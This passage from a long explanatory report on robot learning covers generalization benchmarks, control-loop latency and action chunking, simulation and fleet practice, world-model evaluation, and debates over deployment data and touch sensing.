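Xiaomi-Robotics-1 did well in unfamiliar places but much worse on new combinations of skills. On RoboCasa365, a set of simulated kitchen tasks, it succeeded in 80.2% of attempts at single skills and 32.1% of attempts at combinations it had not trained on.

Some of that drop occurs because longer jobs have more steps that can fail. If a combination has five steps and each works 80.2% of the time, the robot completes 0.802⁵, or 33%, of its attempts, even if it has no trouble putting the steps together. The 32.1% is therefore poor evidence of an inability to combine skills. A comparison with familiar combinations of the same length would separate the two causes.

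Task length explains the model's results less convincingly on the other benchmark, RoboDojo, where it completed 6.6% of the memory tasks and 3.6% of the open-ended ones. If each step succeeded 80.2% of the time, a task would need about 15 steps for the success rate to fall to 3.6%. In a memory task, the robot cannot determine its next movement from the current camera images alone and has to use something it saw earlier.

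### Which gaps are closing

The gap between robots' performance in familiar settings and their performance with new places and objects is closing. Pretraining greatly raised success in unfamiliar settings for both Figure and Xiaomi. These increases alone don't show that the gap is narrowing, since the same pretraining might have helped just as much in familiar rooms. The Qwen team's results are more direct evidence, because the benefit of more pretraining data was clear only in altered surroundings.

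Large-scale robot pretraining also helped the Qwen policy cope with small disturbances, including a moved camera and an unfamiliar arm position, the two changes that sharply reduced performance in *LIBERO-Plus*. The collapses on LIBERO are a good reason to distrust a high score on a narrow benchmark, but they don't reliably indicate what larger models can do.

Figure fully embraces the optimistic view, writing in its introduction to Index that "Generalization is a data problem". The company trained models on four nested portions of Index, the largest eight times the size of the smallest. It used the first three models to predict the fourth's error and was off by only 0.54% of the total change, according to 腾讯科技. But this is error in predicting the robot's next movement, and the reported success rates only compare training with Index and without it, so it is unclear how much of the rise from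 9% to 56% came from the last doubling of data, or how much another would add.

Robot models are getting better at new combinations, but their progress depends more on the variety of the data than on its volume. In Ai and colleagues' tests, π0.7 often succeeded more than 90% of the time on tasks in its training data, and 60% to 80% on new tasks or new pairings of task and robot. Earlier models from the same company mostly could not do the coached kitchen tasks at all. The improvement came from new labels and generated pictures as well as more data, and removing the most varied fifth of the data undid much of it.

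More data alone is much less likely to fix the failures on memory tasks. A policy that receives only the current images cannot determine which drawer a cup came from, however many recordings it trains on, so its error rate cannot fall below a certain level. Adding earlier images to the input removes that particular limit. π0.7 receives up to six past frames from each camera, and it matched or beat specialist policies on several tasks that required memory.

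Open-ended tasks are the most uncertain case. Xiaomi's model scored 3.6% after pretraining on more than 100,000 hours of recordings. That is discouraging, but a single score doesn't show how quickly performance improves with more data. A low score can also come just before a sharp improvement, as it did with XPENG's humanoid.

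## How fast a robot senses and reacts

By the time a robot's arm responds to a camera image, the image is already out of date, and more training data cannot change that. According to one version of the loop-speed explanation, these delays cause many robot failures.

A hand moving at 1 metre per second travels 10 centimetres in 100 milliseconds. If the robot steers it by an image that is 100 milliseconds old, it corrects for a position 10 centimetres behind the hand's actual one. At a tenth of that speed the error is only 1 centimetre, so a robot can make up for slow reactions by moving slowly, as most do.

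### From camera to motor

In *Toward Real-Time VLAs*, Wu, Shen and colleagues (2026) looked for the sources of delay by filming a robot moving rhythmically and a screen showing a time code, then comparing the images with the robot's commands and joint readings.

| Stage | Average time |
|---|---|
| Camera captures and timestamps the image | 17.7 ms |
| Image reaches the computer | 32.8 ms |
| π0.5 computes the next movements | 61.6 ms |
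| Motors respond to the command | 15.3 ms |
| Total | 127.4 ms |

The total leaves out network transfer and time spent in queues. The team also reduced the policy's denoising steps from ten to two, which cut the time it takes to compute movements to 22 milliseconds. This made the computation nearly three times as fast, but the total fell by less than a third, to 88 milliseconds, because the camera and motors were no faster than before.

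These figures come from a desktop graphics card. *VLA-HWBench* (Xu, Tan and colleagues, 2026) timed 18 open models on computers small enough for a robot to carry. On one of them, Nvidia's Jetson AGX Thor, a single computation took between 77 milliseconds and 6.3 seconds without optional speed-ups. Model size explained at most 15% of the variation in computation time. The slowest model, VLA-0, writes its movements as text, one token at a time, and takes 6.3 seconds to produce eight commands, enough for 0.4 seconds of movement in the simulator used for the test. GR00T N1.7 is almost as large and was 53 times faster. A large model can therefore be quick as long as it doesn't generate long strings of text before moving.

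A robot can also send its images to a more powerful computer elsewhere, but the network adds delay. *VLALagBench* (Wen, Xu and colleagues, 2026) simulated this with a robot placing a bowl on a plate that moved at 7.5 centimetres per second. The same policy succeeded in 95% of attempts with a delay of 38 milliseconds, typical of a nearby desktop graphics card on Wi-Fi, and in 41.5% with a delay of 218 milliseconds, typical of a faster chip in a distant data centre. Google DeepMind sells robot developers a smaller VLA, *Gemini Robotics On-Device 2*, that avoids the network delay by running on the robot itself.

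### Moving in chunks

Many robots need a new command every 20 milliseconds, which is faster than a VLA can compute one. With action chunking, the policy gets around this by producing a short sequence of commands at once. π0.6, for example, produces one-second chunks. But while the robot executes a chunk, the policy does not respond to anything new.

Lu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *FASTER*, worked out how long the robot takes to react on average. Let C be the time needed to compute a chunk and E the time the robot spends executing it before switching to the next. If something changes just before the policy takes in a new image, the robot reacts after C. If it changes just afterwards, the robot cannot react until the following chunk is ready. Averaged over all possible moments, the reaction time is

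1.5 C + 0.5 E if the robot stops to compute, and
C + 0.5 E if it computes the next chunk while moving.

If computing takes 100 milliseconds and executing a chunk of actions takes 500, the robot takes an average of 400 milliseconds to react if it stops to compute and 350 if it computes while moving, not counting delays in the camera and motors. For the robot that computes while moving, halving the computing time lowers the average to 300 milliseconds and halving the execution time lowers it to 225, so in this example the length of the chunk matters more than the speed of the model.

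Shorter chunks have their own problems. In *What Makes a VLA Reactive?*, Li, Han and colleagues (2026) had a robot pick cubes from a conveyor belt. One version of π0.5 barely moved at the start of each chunk. When it replanned too soon, the scene had hardly changed, so it predicted the same slow start again and stayed nearly still. It worked best when it executed 15 commands before replanning.

*React When You Need To* (2026) proposes replanning quickly only when the scene has changed. Li and colleagues instead triggered replanning based on the policy's uncertainty about its next movement, but this never beat replanning at the best fixed interval. A policy's uncertainty about a grasp can be low just before the object moves away.

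### Computing during the movement

Each new chunk also has to join up with the old one. If the old chunk takes the arm over an obstacle and the new one takes it underneath, a sudden switch makes the arm jerk, and averaging the two may lead it straight into the obstacle.

Black, Galliker and Levine (2025), in *Real-Time Execution of Action Chunking Flow Policies*, introduced a method called real-time chunking to prevent this. Suppose that a chunk contains 50 commands of 20 milliseconds each, and that computing a new one takes 120 milliseconds, or six commands:

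1. After 25 commands, the policy takes in new images and starts on the next chunk. The robot continues with the old one.
2. The robot will execute six more old commands before the new chunk is ready, so the software fixes the first six commands of the new chunk to match them.
3. The software pulls the next 19 commands towards the old plan, strongly at first and then less and less, which leaves room for the new images to change them.
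4. The policy generates the last 25 commands freely, because the old chunk doesn't extend that far.
5. The robot switches to the new chunk at its seventh command.

Black and colleagues tested real-time chunking on six jobs for two-armed robots, including folding laundry, plugging in an Ethernet cable and lighting a candle with a match. They also added 100 or 200 milliseconds of delay, as a larger model or a distant server might. Robots using real-time chunking worked as fast with the added delay as without it, while robots that paused to compute slowed steadily as the delay grew. With the added delay, robots using two versions that averaged overlapping chunks shook so violently that their safety stop triggered.

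The method increased the computing time from 76 to 97 milliseconds. It also doesn't help the robot react to surprises, because the fixed commands cannot take new images into account. With a delay of 300 milliseconds, the robot is always committed to its next 300 milliseconds of movement. The experiments show that a robot can light a match despite such a delay, but the match and candle in that task don't move on their own.

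### A slow planner and a fast mover

The third remedy is to divide the work between two models, as in Figure's Helix. Google's current version separates them further. *Introducing Gemini Robotics ER 2* (Hansen and Xu, 2026) describes ER 2 as a "high-level brain" that processes continuous video, plans the steps of a job and passes each step to a VLA. ER 2 can plan the next step while the VLA carries out the current one, so the robot doesn't have to pause to plan.

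When developers asked the planner to pinpoint events in a video, such as the moment to stop pouring coffee, it was off by 0.96 seconds on average. An error that size is acceptable for starting the next chore but far too large for saving a falling cup, so quick corrections have to come from the fast model. That model usually has to be small to be fast, which limits what it can learn. It may regrasp a slipping towel in time, but if someone takes the towel away, the robot has to wait for the slow planner to make a new plan.

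### Success with added delay

Wen and colleagues made the most systematic measurements, varying the delay in four simulated tasks and running 200 attempts for each setting. When targets moved at 10 centimetres per second and the robot paused to compute, a 100-millisecond delay cut π0.5's success at placing a bowl on a plate from 71.5% to 40.5%, but its success at picking a bowl off a moving cabinet fell only from 86.5% to 74%. When the targets hardly moved, even a 200-millisecond delay changed success rates by only a few percentage points.

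Placing the bowl is harder because its centre has to land within 3 centimetres of the plate's centre. In 200 milliseconds the plate moves 2 centimetres, which uses up most of that margin. Dropping a package into a moving basket allows more error, and the main problem there was that the arm fell behind when it paused. With a 200-millisecond delay, computing while moving raised success from 48.5% to 81.5%.

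A small physical arm running a different policy showed the same pattern. With stationary objects, it succeeded in every attempt, even with a 467-millisecond delay. When a small bag moved at 2 centimetres per second, the arm picked it up and put it in a bowl in three of five attempts with a 267-millisecond delay, and in none of five with a 467-millisecond delay.

Even without the computing delay, π0.5's success rate at placing the bowl on the plate fell from 93.5% when the plate was nearly stationary to 71.5% when it moved at 10 centimetres per second. One reason is that the robot still executed a quarter of a second of movement before observing the scene again. When the plate moved at 12.5 centimetres per second, a robot that replanned at every command succeeded in 70% of attempts despite a 50-millisecond delay, while one with no delay that replanned after every five commands succeeded in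 51.5%.

Training is another likely reason. The policies had learned from demonstrations with stationary objects, and they moved the arm at nearly the same pace however fast the target was going. On Li and colleagues' real conveyor belt, sending commands at 30 per second instead of 20 made the arm carry out the same plan faster. This raised the best method's success on the fast belt from 13% to 93%, in 15 attempts at each rate. Cutting the computing delay alone did not help in that study. A version of Lu and colleagues' method, which sends the first movements before the rest of the chunk is ready, had a shorter delay than real-time chunking but did no better.

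Delay can also worsen the performance of a policy trained without it. *Emergent Dexterity via Diverse Resets and Large-Scale Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes a small policy that normally computes a command in 5 milliseconds. When its developers raised this to 60 milliseconds, the robot jittered and did substantially worse.

Most popular benchmarks would miss much of this because their objects stay still. *Reflex* (Chen, Zhang and Li, 2026) and *DynamicVLA* (2026) both make this criticism. High scores on those benchmarks are therefore weak evidence that a robot reacts fast enough.

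### Why speed changes the task

Generalist's GEN-1 folds a box in 12.1 seconds, while GEN-0 and Physical Intelligence's π0 each take about 34 seconds on identical boxes. These times cover only the period from the first touch to the last fold. GEN-1 also packs a phone 2.8 times as fast as GEN-0.

A robot cannot get such results by simply replaying its demonstrations faster. If it makes the same movement 2.8 times as fast, every acceleration rises by a factor of 2.8², or about 8, and so do the forces needed to accelerate the box. A cardboard flap that used to stay where the gripper left it may now swing past that point, and a grip that was firm enough may slip. The camera images blur more, and the hand travels 2.8 times as far during any delay. Slow work is nearly quasi-static, meaning that objects stop almost as soon as the robot stops pushing them, but this becomes less true as the robot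 speeds up.

GEN-1 ended up faster than its demonstrations. Generalist credits practice, a new way of running the model on the robot, and pretraining on recordings of people working at full speed. It doesn't say how much each contributed, so a quicker control loop may account for some of the added speed.

Teleoperated demonstrations are slow partly because the operator has to see what the robot did, decide what to do next and wait for the arm to respond. Without a sense of touch, the operator also has to stop and check by eye that the gripper is holding the object. Behaviour cloning copies these pauses, so a robot may move slowly because it learned to, even if its computer could keep up with much faster movement.

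### Human reaction times

People take about 200 milliseconds to react deliberately to something they see, yet they are far more dexterous than robots. *Neuro Inspired Robotics* (Zhang and Deng, 2026) surveys how the nervous system makes this possible. The table compares the paper's figures with those for robots.

| Response | Person | Robot |
|---|---|---|
| Resisting a push on the arm | About 30 ms | As little as 1 ms |
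| Tightening the grip when an object slips | About 74 ms | Often no separate reflex |
| Correcting a reach by sight | 100–150 ms | About 127 ms in the system measured above, plus any wait for the next chunk |

A robot's motor controllers react faster than any human reflex, adjusting the joints up to 1,000 times a second. But they only move the joints toward the position the policy set. If the hand meets an unexpected obstacle, they push harder until something gives way or they reach a limit. The human grip reflex is more useful because it tightens the fingers just enough to stop an object from slipping, before the person is aware of the slip. Muscles also give a little when pushed, which absorbs small errors without delay.

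For slower corrections, the brain relies on prediction. On the leading account, the cerebellum receives a copy of each command to the arm and predicts where the arm will be, so visual information, which arrives late, only has to correct that prediction. People also catch a ball by predicting how gravity will move it and timing their grip to match. This expectation is so strong that astronauts still rely on it in orbit, where the ball no longer falls.

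Engineers can give robots predictions of this kind. *Intercepting the Future* (2026) describes a policy that predicts three to five commands ahead, or 100 to 167 milliseconds. Computing the prediction adds 68 milliseconds, which brings the total delay to 158 milliseconds, but the prediction covers most or all of that delay.

The human comparison is strong evidence that a delay of 100 or 200 milliseconds does not rule out dexterity, but weaker evidence that robots need the brain's solutions. Zhang and Deng present their proposals as hypotheses to test.

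### Where delay matters

Teleoperation tests the loop explanation more directly. When a person steers a robot, the robot's delays add to the person's reaction time, so this loop is usually no faster than the policy's. Yet operators can fold laundry, plug in cables and load dishwashers this way, slowly but well enough to record the demonstrations that policies learn from. In the π0.7 tests, experienced operators usually managed to fold a shirt even with unfamiliar robot arms. Slow reactions therefore can't be the main reason robots fail at chores like these, where nearly everything stays still until the robot touches it.

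If real-time chunking keeps the movements smooth, a robot can do most housework even when its large model takes a few hundred milliseconds to compute the next chunk of actions. Several seconds would be too long even for folding towels, because the robot would finish its current chunk and have to wait.

Delay limits a robot when the distance an object moves before the robot reacts is close to the error the task allows. This can happen when a robot picks items from a conveyor belt, takes something from a person's moving hand or catches a ball. Prediction helps with these tasks because the motion is fairly regular. Lu and colleagues' robot even played table tennis.

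Accidents are harder to predict. A glass that slips out of a gripper falls about 3 centimetres in 74 milliseconds, the time a human grip reflex takes. A robot that acts in half-second chunks takes 350 milliseconds on average to react, and by then the glass has fallen 60 centimetres, most of the way from a kitchen counter to the floor.

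## How fast a robot gathers experience

A robot that reacts quickly can still take weeks to improve. In the second version of the loop-speed explanation, the cause is a slow learning loop, the cycle of trying a policy and retraining it.

### What slows physical practice

Physical practice runs in real time. A robot that needs two and a half minutes to pack a phone can make at most 24 attempts an hour. The actual number is lower because someone has to empty the box after each attempt and put the phone, charger, cable, case and manual back where they started. Resets also slowed Physical Intelligence's practice with the Ethernet cable. *WorldSample* (2026) calls physical trial and error the fundamental bottleneck for reinforcement learning on real robots.

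Robots also break. *Solving Rubik's Cube with a Robot Hand* (Akkaya, Andrychowicz and colleagues, 2019) describes how OpenAI worked with a manufacturer to strengthen parts of a hand that kept failing. New tensioners made the finger tendons last five to ten times as long.

Good engineering can keep such interruptions small. *Learning from Fleet Experience* (2026) describes 96 robots that practised at the same time. A fault occurred somewhere in the fleet every 22 minutes on average, or about once every 35 hours per robot. The software restarted each failed robot while the others carried on, so the robots lost only 1.3% of their time to faults. But people still had to reset every scene and mark every attempt as a success or a failure.

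### Telling 95% from 99%

Developers need many trials to tell whether retraining improved a policy, because a policy that succeeds 95% of the time has about a 36% chance (0.95²⁰) of completing 20 trials without a failure.

A standard formula gives the number of trials n that each of two policies needs:

n ≈ 7.84 · [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₁ − p₂)²

Here p₁ and p₂ are the true success rates. The 7.84 comes from two common conventions, a 5% risk of seeing a difference that doesn't exist and an 80% chance of detecting one that does. For 95% and 99%,

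n ≈ 7.84 · (0.0475 + 0.0099) / 0.04² ≈ 280.

Testing both policies therefore takes about 560 trials. If each takes three minutes, including the reset, that is 28 robot-hours, with a person there throughout.

| True success rates | Trials per policy | Robot-hours for both policies |
|---|---|---|
| 50% and 90% | 17 | 1.7 |
| 95% and 99% | 280 | 28 |
| 98% and 99% | 2,300 | 230 |

The learning loop therefore slows down as robots get better. A laboratory can notice a big early improvement in an afternoon, but it needs days to confirm the smaller improvements that come later and make a robot useful.

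*Learning from Fleet Experience* reports 120 trials of each policy, which is a lot for robotics. The best phone-packing policy succeeded in 118 of them. The 95% confidence interval for its success rate runs from about 94% to 99.5%, so even 120 trials are too few to distinguish a policy that succeeds 95% of the time from one that succeeds 99% of the time.

### Practising in simulation

Simulation removes most of these costs. The usual procedure has four steps:

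1. Engineers build a model of the robot and the objects. Akkaya and colleagues sent the same commands to the real hand and the simulated one, then adjusted the model until the joints moved alike.
2. A computer runs many copies at once, resets each one instantly and scores it automatically. Even at normal speed, the 200,000 parallel environments that Figure used for balance and walking would produce about 23 years of practice every hour.
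3. Each copy gets slightly different physics, such as a heavier object or a more slippery surface, so the policy can't rely on one exact set of conditions. Roboticists call this domain randomization.
4. The developers run the policy on the physical robot. If the real weight and friction fall within the simulated ranges, the real world is just one more variation.

OpenAI's 2019 robot hand is the classic example. The company trained it entirely in simulation, on roughly 13,000 years of experience. The training software widened the range of simulated physics whenever the policy could handle the current range. By the end, the simulated cube weighed anywhere from 36 to 158 grams, and gravity ranged from about 60% to 140% of normal.

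On an easier task, turning a block to a series of target positions, this variety greatly improved performance on the physical hand but not in simulation. The company trained one policy on ranges that engineers had chosen and another on the automatically widened ones, for the same length of time. In simulation, the first policy managed 42.5 turns in a row out of a possible 50, and the second managed 40.5. On the physical hand, the first averaged 2.7 and the second 13.3.

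The policy also had a memory, which let it adapt to the cube the robot was holding. In simulated tests, it flipped the cube about 1.6 seconds faster after some practice than on its first try, and it slowed down again when the researchers erased its memory.

Results on the real cube were modest. A conventional program worked out which faces to turn, so the hand only had to carry out the moves. Akkaya and colleagues report that in ten trials with a difficult scramble, using a cube with built-in sensors, the hand got at least halfway through the moves six times and finished twice. With cameras alone, it got halfway twice and never finished.

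### Why walking came first

Small simulator errors, which Goldberg blames for failures in manipulation, matter much less in walking. A walking robot mostly needs an accurate model of its body, which its manufacturer knows and which barely changes between trials. Its feet touch fairly hard ground in a few places, and if a foot slips slightly, the next step can correct the error.

The robotics company Skild AI makes a similar distinction within locomotion in *One Model, Any Scenario* (2025). It observes that humanoids have done cartwheels and backflips for years, yet hardly any could reliably climb an arbitrary staircase. Acrobatics mostly happens in free space, but on stairs the robot has to see each step and adjust its movements to it. Manipulation requires even more of this adjustment, because the robot has to respond to every object it touches, and the objects move.

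A small error in simulated friction can make a grasp that works in simulation fail on a real robot. Suppose a gripper squeezes a glass from both sides with a force of 5 newtons, and the simulator assumes a friction coefficient of 0.5. The grip can hold 2 × 0.5 × 5 = 5 newtons, or about 510 grams. If the glass is damp and the real coefficient is 0.4, the grip can hold only about 410 grams, so a 450-gram glass that stays put in simulation will slip out of the real gripper.

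Varying the friction during training would teach the robot to squeeze harder. A harder grip works for a sturdy glass but might crush a paper cup. Domain randomization helps when one way of moving suits the whole range of conditions, which is more often true of walking than of grasping.

Soft materials are even harder to simulate. Six numbers describe a rigid box's position and orientation, but a towel can crease anywhere, so a simulator has to track many points on it and estimate how the cloth stretches, bends and rubs against itself. Varying these estimates cannot make up for an effect the simulator leaves out.

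Better simulation is only one reason walking advanced faster. *Reinforcement Learning from Real-Robot Interaction without High-Quality State Estimates* (2026) cites work by Smith and colleagues in which a four-legged robot learned to walk forward in 20 minutes of practice on physical hardware. Walking also seems easier to learn, because success is simple to measure and there are no objects to put back between attempts.

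### Skild's soccer player

Robots now learn skills well beyond walking in simulation. *Boston Dynamics Atlas Nails Ghost Rabona for World Cup* (Tech Times, June 2026) describes how Boston Dynamics taught its humanoid Atlas an elaborate soccer kick. The company started from recordings of human movement and ran about a year of simulated practice in a day.

Three months later, Skild AI presented a humanoid that plays soccer against people and other robots. *Physical Self-Play* (2026) reports more than 140 years of simulated matches, in which the policy played against recent versions of itself. The only objective was to score. The opponents improved along with the policy, and it began to dribble past defenders, shield the ball and tackle, although Skild had not rewarded any of these separately.

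The policy first trained on drills in kicking and in dribbling at different speeds and in different directions, according to Humanoids Daily's *Skild AI’s S1 Learns Soccer* (2026). Each drill had its own reward and a human movement to follow. Self-play then combined and adapted these skills, so the policy did not learn the whole game from scoring alone. It was also built on S1, a model that Skild had pretrained on human videos, teleoperation and other data.

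The result shows that practice in simulation can produce fast, flexible behaviour that works on a physical robot. Skild has published videos but no match statistics, so it is hard to judge how well the behaviour works. The company also hasn't said how long the training took or how many matches ran in parallel, so we can't work out from the 140 years how much faster than real time the training ran.

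Skild says it is already extending self-play to everyday tasks. Soccer suits the method unusually well because a goal is easy to detect, an opponent sets the right level of difficulty, and the only object is a ball that the robot kicks. Folding a towel involves no opponent and far more complicated contact.

### Fleets that practise together

For jobs that simulators handle badly, developers can gather experience faster by using more robots. In *Learning while Deploying*, Wang, Li and colleagues (2026) ran 16 two-armed robots for four hours and collected about 60 robot-hours of experience. The robots shared one policy and practised eight tasks, such as restocking grocery shelves and brewing tea, while people corrected them when necessary.

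The policy's average score afterwards was 0.95. On the four longest tasks it scored 0.91, compared with 0.68 for a policy trained only on demonstrations. These scores include partial credit. A version of DAgger with the same four hours of practice scored 0.73 on the long tasks, so the learning method mattered as well as the amount of experience.

*Learning from Fleet Experience* went further by using no new corrections. When a robot failed, software took about three seconds of recording from just before the failure and searched the fleet's successful attempts for similar moments. The policy then trained more heavily on what the successful robots had done next.

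The policy started at 79.2% success on phone packing. Practice with 16 robots raised this to 86.7%, and practice with 96 raised it to 98.3%, measured on two robots that were not used in training. Across all five tasks in the study, the final policies succeeded in 97.3% of attempts on average, almost 17 percentage points above the success rate of human teleoperators.

Each robot practised for the same length of time whatever the size of the fleet, so the larger fleets also collected more data, and their success fits either the data or the loop explanation. Another experiment in the study comes closer to separating the two. With 16 robots packing phones, the team varied how often the robots received the latest version of the policy:

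| Training steps between updates | Success rate |
|---|---|
| 100 | 75.0% |
| 500 | 86.7% |
| 1,500 | 80.0% |

The shortest interval did worst, though it should have done best if a faster loop were always better. With 120 trials each, the gap between 500 and 1,500 steps could easily be chance. So this experiment gives little support to the idea that shorter rounds help in themselves.

Choosing what to practise made a larger difference. When the team switched off the search for moments similar to the failures, the success rate fell from 86.7% to 64.2%, lower than before the robots practised.

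*Mulligan* (Ankile, Dong and colleagues, 2026) explains why unselective practice can be wasteful. One policy succeeded 86% of the time, and 95% of its failures came from a quarter of the starting positions. It therefore failed in about half of its attempts from those positions and in fewer than 1% from the rest. If an operator places the objects at random, three out of four attempts will teach the robot almost nothing.

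Their method starts some attempts from positions where the policy has just failed and the rest from positions it has rarely tried. On three precise tasks, such as threading a nut onto a peg, the final policies succeeded 10 to 34 percentage points more often than policies trained on corrections from random positions, with the same number of practice attempts. Part of this gain came from a second network that chose between possible movements, but in simulation the choice of starting positions also helped by itself.

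Ankile and colleagues also found a weakness in some of the best-known methods for practice on physical robots. These methods get their strongest results in tests where objects start within a few centimetres of the same place. In a simulated nut-placing task, one of these methods succeeded 84% of the time when starting positions varied little and never when they varied widely. Human help raised these rates only to 94% and 2%. A robot that becomes reliable at a workbench after a few hours of practice may therefore still be unreliable in a kitchen, where objects are rarely in the same place twice.

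### Testing without a robot

Developers can also save time by testing policies off the robot. Gao, Sadigh and colleagues (2026) point out in *Grounding Robot Generalization in Training Data via Retrieval-Augmented VLMs* that ordinary simulators offer limited variety and have a sim-to-real gap. Several teams now use a world model trained on video of real robots. The policy receives an image and chooses a movement, the world model generates the next image, and the cycle repeats. A vision-language model then scores the video.

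*RoboWorld* (Jeon, Ye and colleagues, 2026) tested eight policies this way and compared the scores with a large set of real trials. The correlation was 0.989, where 1 would be perfect agreement. The 4,186 generated trials took 100 hours of computing on a high-end graphics chip. Physical robots could have done them in about 35 hours at 30 seconds each, not counting resets. But with generated trials nobody has to reset a table, and a company can rent a hundred chips for an hour more easily than it can find a hundred robots and operators.

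A high correlation is easier to achieve when some policies are much better than others, and it doesn't mean that each score is accurate. *PrimeSim* (2026) compared two world models with a conventional simulator. One had a correlation of 0.91 but underrated the three best policies by 12 to 18 percentage points. The better one was off by an average of 2.8 points, which is impressive but still most of the difference between scores of 95% and 99%.

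World models can also overestimate how often a robot succeeds. The baseline model in *DreamTrue* (2026) sometimes generated a completed task after the robot had missed its grasp. Additional training cut the average error in success rates from 12.9 to 7.1 points. *BWM* (2026) lists six world models whose correlations with a simulator range from 0.48 to 0.99, so how well the method works depends heavily on which model a team uses.

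*Reading, Writing, Sharing, and Interacting with the World through Video* (2026) also warns that a world model that ranks familiar policies correctly may misjudge one that reaches new situations or exploits the model's mistakes. A policy that has improved through practice may do both. Jeon and colleagues add that their model has trouble keeping objects consistent during sustained contact, which conventional simulators also handle poorly.

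For now, these tests are most useful for discarding weak policies without running them on a robot. Developers still need a robot to measure the last few percentage points of performance.

### Data from robots at work

Goldberg would instead have customers pay for the robots' practice. He argues that general-purpose robots need varied data from real work, but nobody can collect it from such robots because they don't exist yet. Factories already run thousands of robots around the clock, but they save little of the data, partly because welding the same joint all day teaches a robot nothing new.

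He proposes starting with narrow, conventionally engineered robots, such as Ambi's parcel sorters, and collecting the data while they do paid work. He calls this the safest bet for the next few years.

The roboticist Chris Paxton doubts that deployed robots will produce such useful data. In *How Much Is Robot Deployment Data Worth?*, Paxton argues that customers need success rates between 97% and 99.9%, and that the easiest way to reach them is to restrict the job. But if a robot always sees the same parts in the same positions, its data hardly helps with the next job. Most deployments also need specialized support teams, which makes it hard to add more of them.

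Paxton's second argument is that robots improve more slowly as they get better, because they produce fewer failures to learn from. Xiaomi took about four months to raise a robot's success rate at inserting a nut from 90.2% to 98%. A robot needs about 1,000 attempts to produce 100 failures at the lower rate and 5,000 at the higher one.

Self-driving cars are a good test of Goldberg's plan because they should suit it better than almost anything else. Driving is a single task, it is valuable enough to justify collecting data indefinitely, and cars keep encountering new situations on the road. Yet Paxton notes that Tesla's millions of miles of driving data were not enough on their own to produce a working robotaxi, and that the company deployed its robotaxis with human drivers ready to intervene.

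Goldberg can respond by pointing to Waymo, which runs robot taxis in several American cities and, he has heard, combines learning with conventional engineering, as he recommends. The two companies' experience suggests that deployment data can help a well-engineered system, but that a large amount of it is not enough. Neither case shows that mastering one job makes a very different job easier, which is what a general-purpose robot would need.

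Likewise, the fleet experiments show that robots can improve at the tasks they practise, but not that 96 robots packing phones would learn anything about laundry. Physical Intelligence's finding that π0.7 depended on the most varied fifth of its robot data also favours Paxton's view.

Skild AI argues that researchers also learn things from deployment that they would otherwise miss, such as who repairs the robot and what happens when a factory changes its process. This knowledge can guide research even if the recordings are repetitive.

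Paxton makes an exception for homes, where new situations never run out. Companies such as 1X and Weave Robotics can have an operator take over remotely when a household robot gets stuck, which can turn a failure into a demonstration of something the policy couldn't do. Paxton still considers this a painfully slow way to get the right data. It also depends on the operator's time, as teleoperation in a laboratory does.

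## Touch, force and hands

Most robot recordings contain only camera images and movements. If skilled handling depends on what the hand feels, collecting more of these recordings may not help much. Rodney Brooks, whose companies built the Roomba vacuum cleaner and the Baxter factory robot, has made the best-known version of this argument.

### Brooks's argument

Brooks set it out in September 2025, in *Why Today’s Humanoids Won’t Learn Dexterity*. Figure and Tesla had both said that they would teach humanoids manual skills from video of people at work, and Brooks thinks this cannot succeed. The argument has four premises:

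1. Learning from large datasets succeeded with speech, images and text because engineers already knew how to prepare the signal. Speech software, for example, typically cuts the sound into frames of about 25 milliseconds and splits each one into frequency bands. Telephone engineers had developed such techniques by working out which parts of a voice a distant listener needs.
2. Nobody has done this for touch. There is no established way to record a touch, send it somewhere else and play it back.
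3. Human dexterity depends on touch and force. The hairless skin of a hand contains about 17,000 receptors that respond to light pressure, with about 1,000 at the tip of each finger. Other nerve endings report the stretch and tension in the muscles.
4. Video records none of this, and teleoperation adds very little of it.

Brooks concludes that "collecting just visual data is not collecting the right data", however much of it a company collects.

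Brooks supports the third premise with two videos from Roland Johansson's laboratory at Umeå University. In the first, a woman takes a match from a box and lights it in seven seconds. In the second, an anaesthetic has numbed her fingertips. She fumbles repeatedly and takes about four times as long, but she lights the match. The videos show how much touch helps and that someone with a lifetime of practice can manage without feeling in the fingertips, but not whether she could have learned the skill that way.

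Brooks's argument is about data, and he does not claim that learning itself fails. He accepts that learning transformed speech recognition and computer vision, and he praises an MIT experiment that collects touch data, in which a person wears a glove with a robot hand fixed about 10 centimetres from their own. Sensors on the robot hand record each contact.

He has a separate doubt about what robots learn. Most policies turn what the robot senses now directly into a movement, whereas people seem to follow a plan and use touch to adjust it. A robot with excellent touch sensors could still fail because it lacks such a plan, so experiments showing that touch helps support only the claim about data.

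The first premise has weakened since the early successes Brooks describes. Image recognition first advanced quickly with networks that engineers had designed to detect a pattern in the same way anywhere in a picture. Many newer vision networks lack most of that built-in structure and learn it from data. But the rest of the argument does not depend on this premise. A network cannot learn from a signal that nobody recorded, unless it can infer the signal from the images. Brooks and the companies disagree mainly about how much a network can infer this way.

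### How touch sensors work

A force sensor in a robot's wrist or joints measures the overall push or twist on the arm. Tactile sensors measure what happens at the contact itself, such as where the object presses and how the surface deforms, as Shan, Zhou and colleagues (2026) explain in the survey *Learning Physical Interaction*. Zorin, Si and colleagues (2026), in *TacO*, compared six tactile sensors, including these four:

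| Sensor | How it works | What it measures | Price |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pressure grid | Pressing changes the electrical resistance | Pressure at 384 points | $35 |
| Magnetic pad | Magnets shift inside a flexible block | Pressure and sideways force, in little spatial detail | $35 |
| Contact microphone | A disc under the fingertip picks up vibrations | Impacts and slipping, but not their location | $27 |
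| Gel with a camera | A camera films a soft membrane from inside | Pressure, sideways force and the shape of the contact | $965 |

Sideways force, or shear, shows how hard an object is pulling against the grip. Some gel sensors measure it by tracking a pattern of dots on the membrane. In *Which Physical Tactile Cues Matter for Contact-Rich Imitation Learning?*, Qin, Huang and colleagues (2026) tested the signals from one such sensor separately. Across three tasks, the movement of the dots raised success from 58% to 74%, while the depth and shape of the dent raised it only to 67%.

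Unlike a camera, a touch sensor has to press and rub against everything the robot handles, usually with a soft surface. In *On the Importance of Tactile Sensing for Imitation Learning*, Funk, Chen and colleagues (2025) taught a robot to light matches. They had to cover part of each match with a printed cone because direct contact could easily tear the sensor's gel. The readings also drift. When Zorin and colleagues pressed on each sensor 60 times over an hour, the pressure grid's resting value changed.

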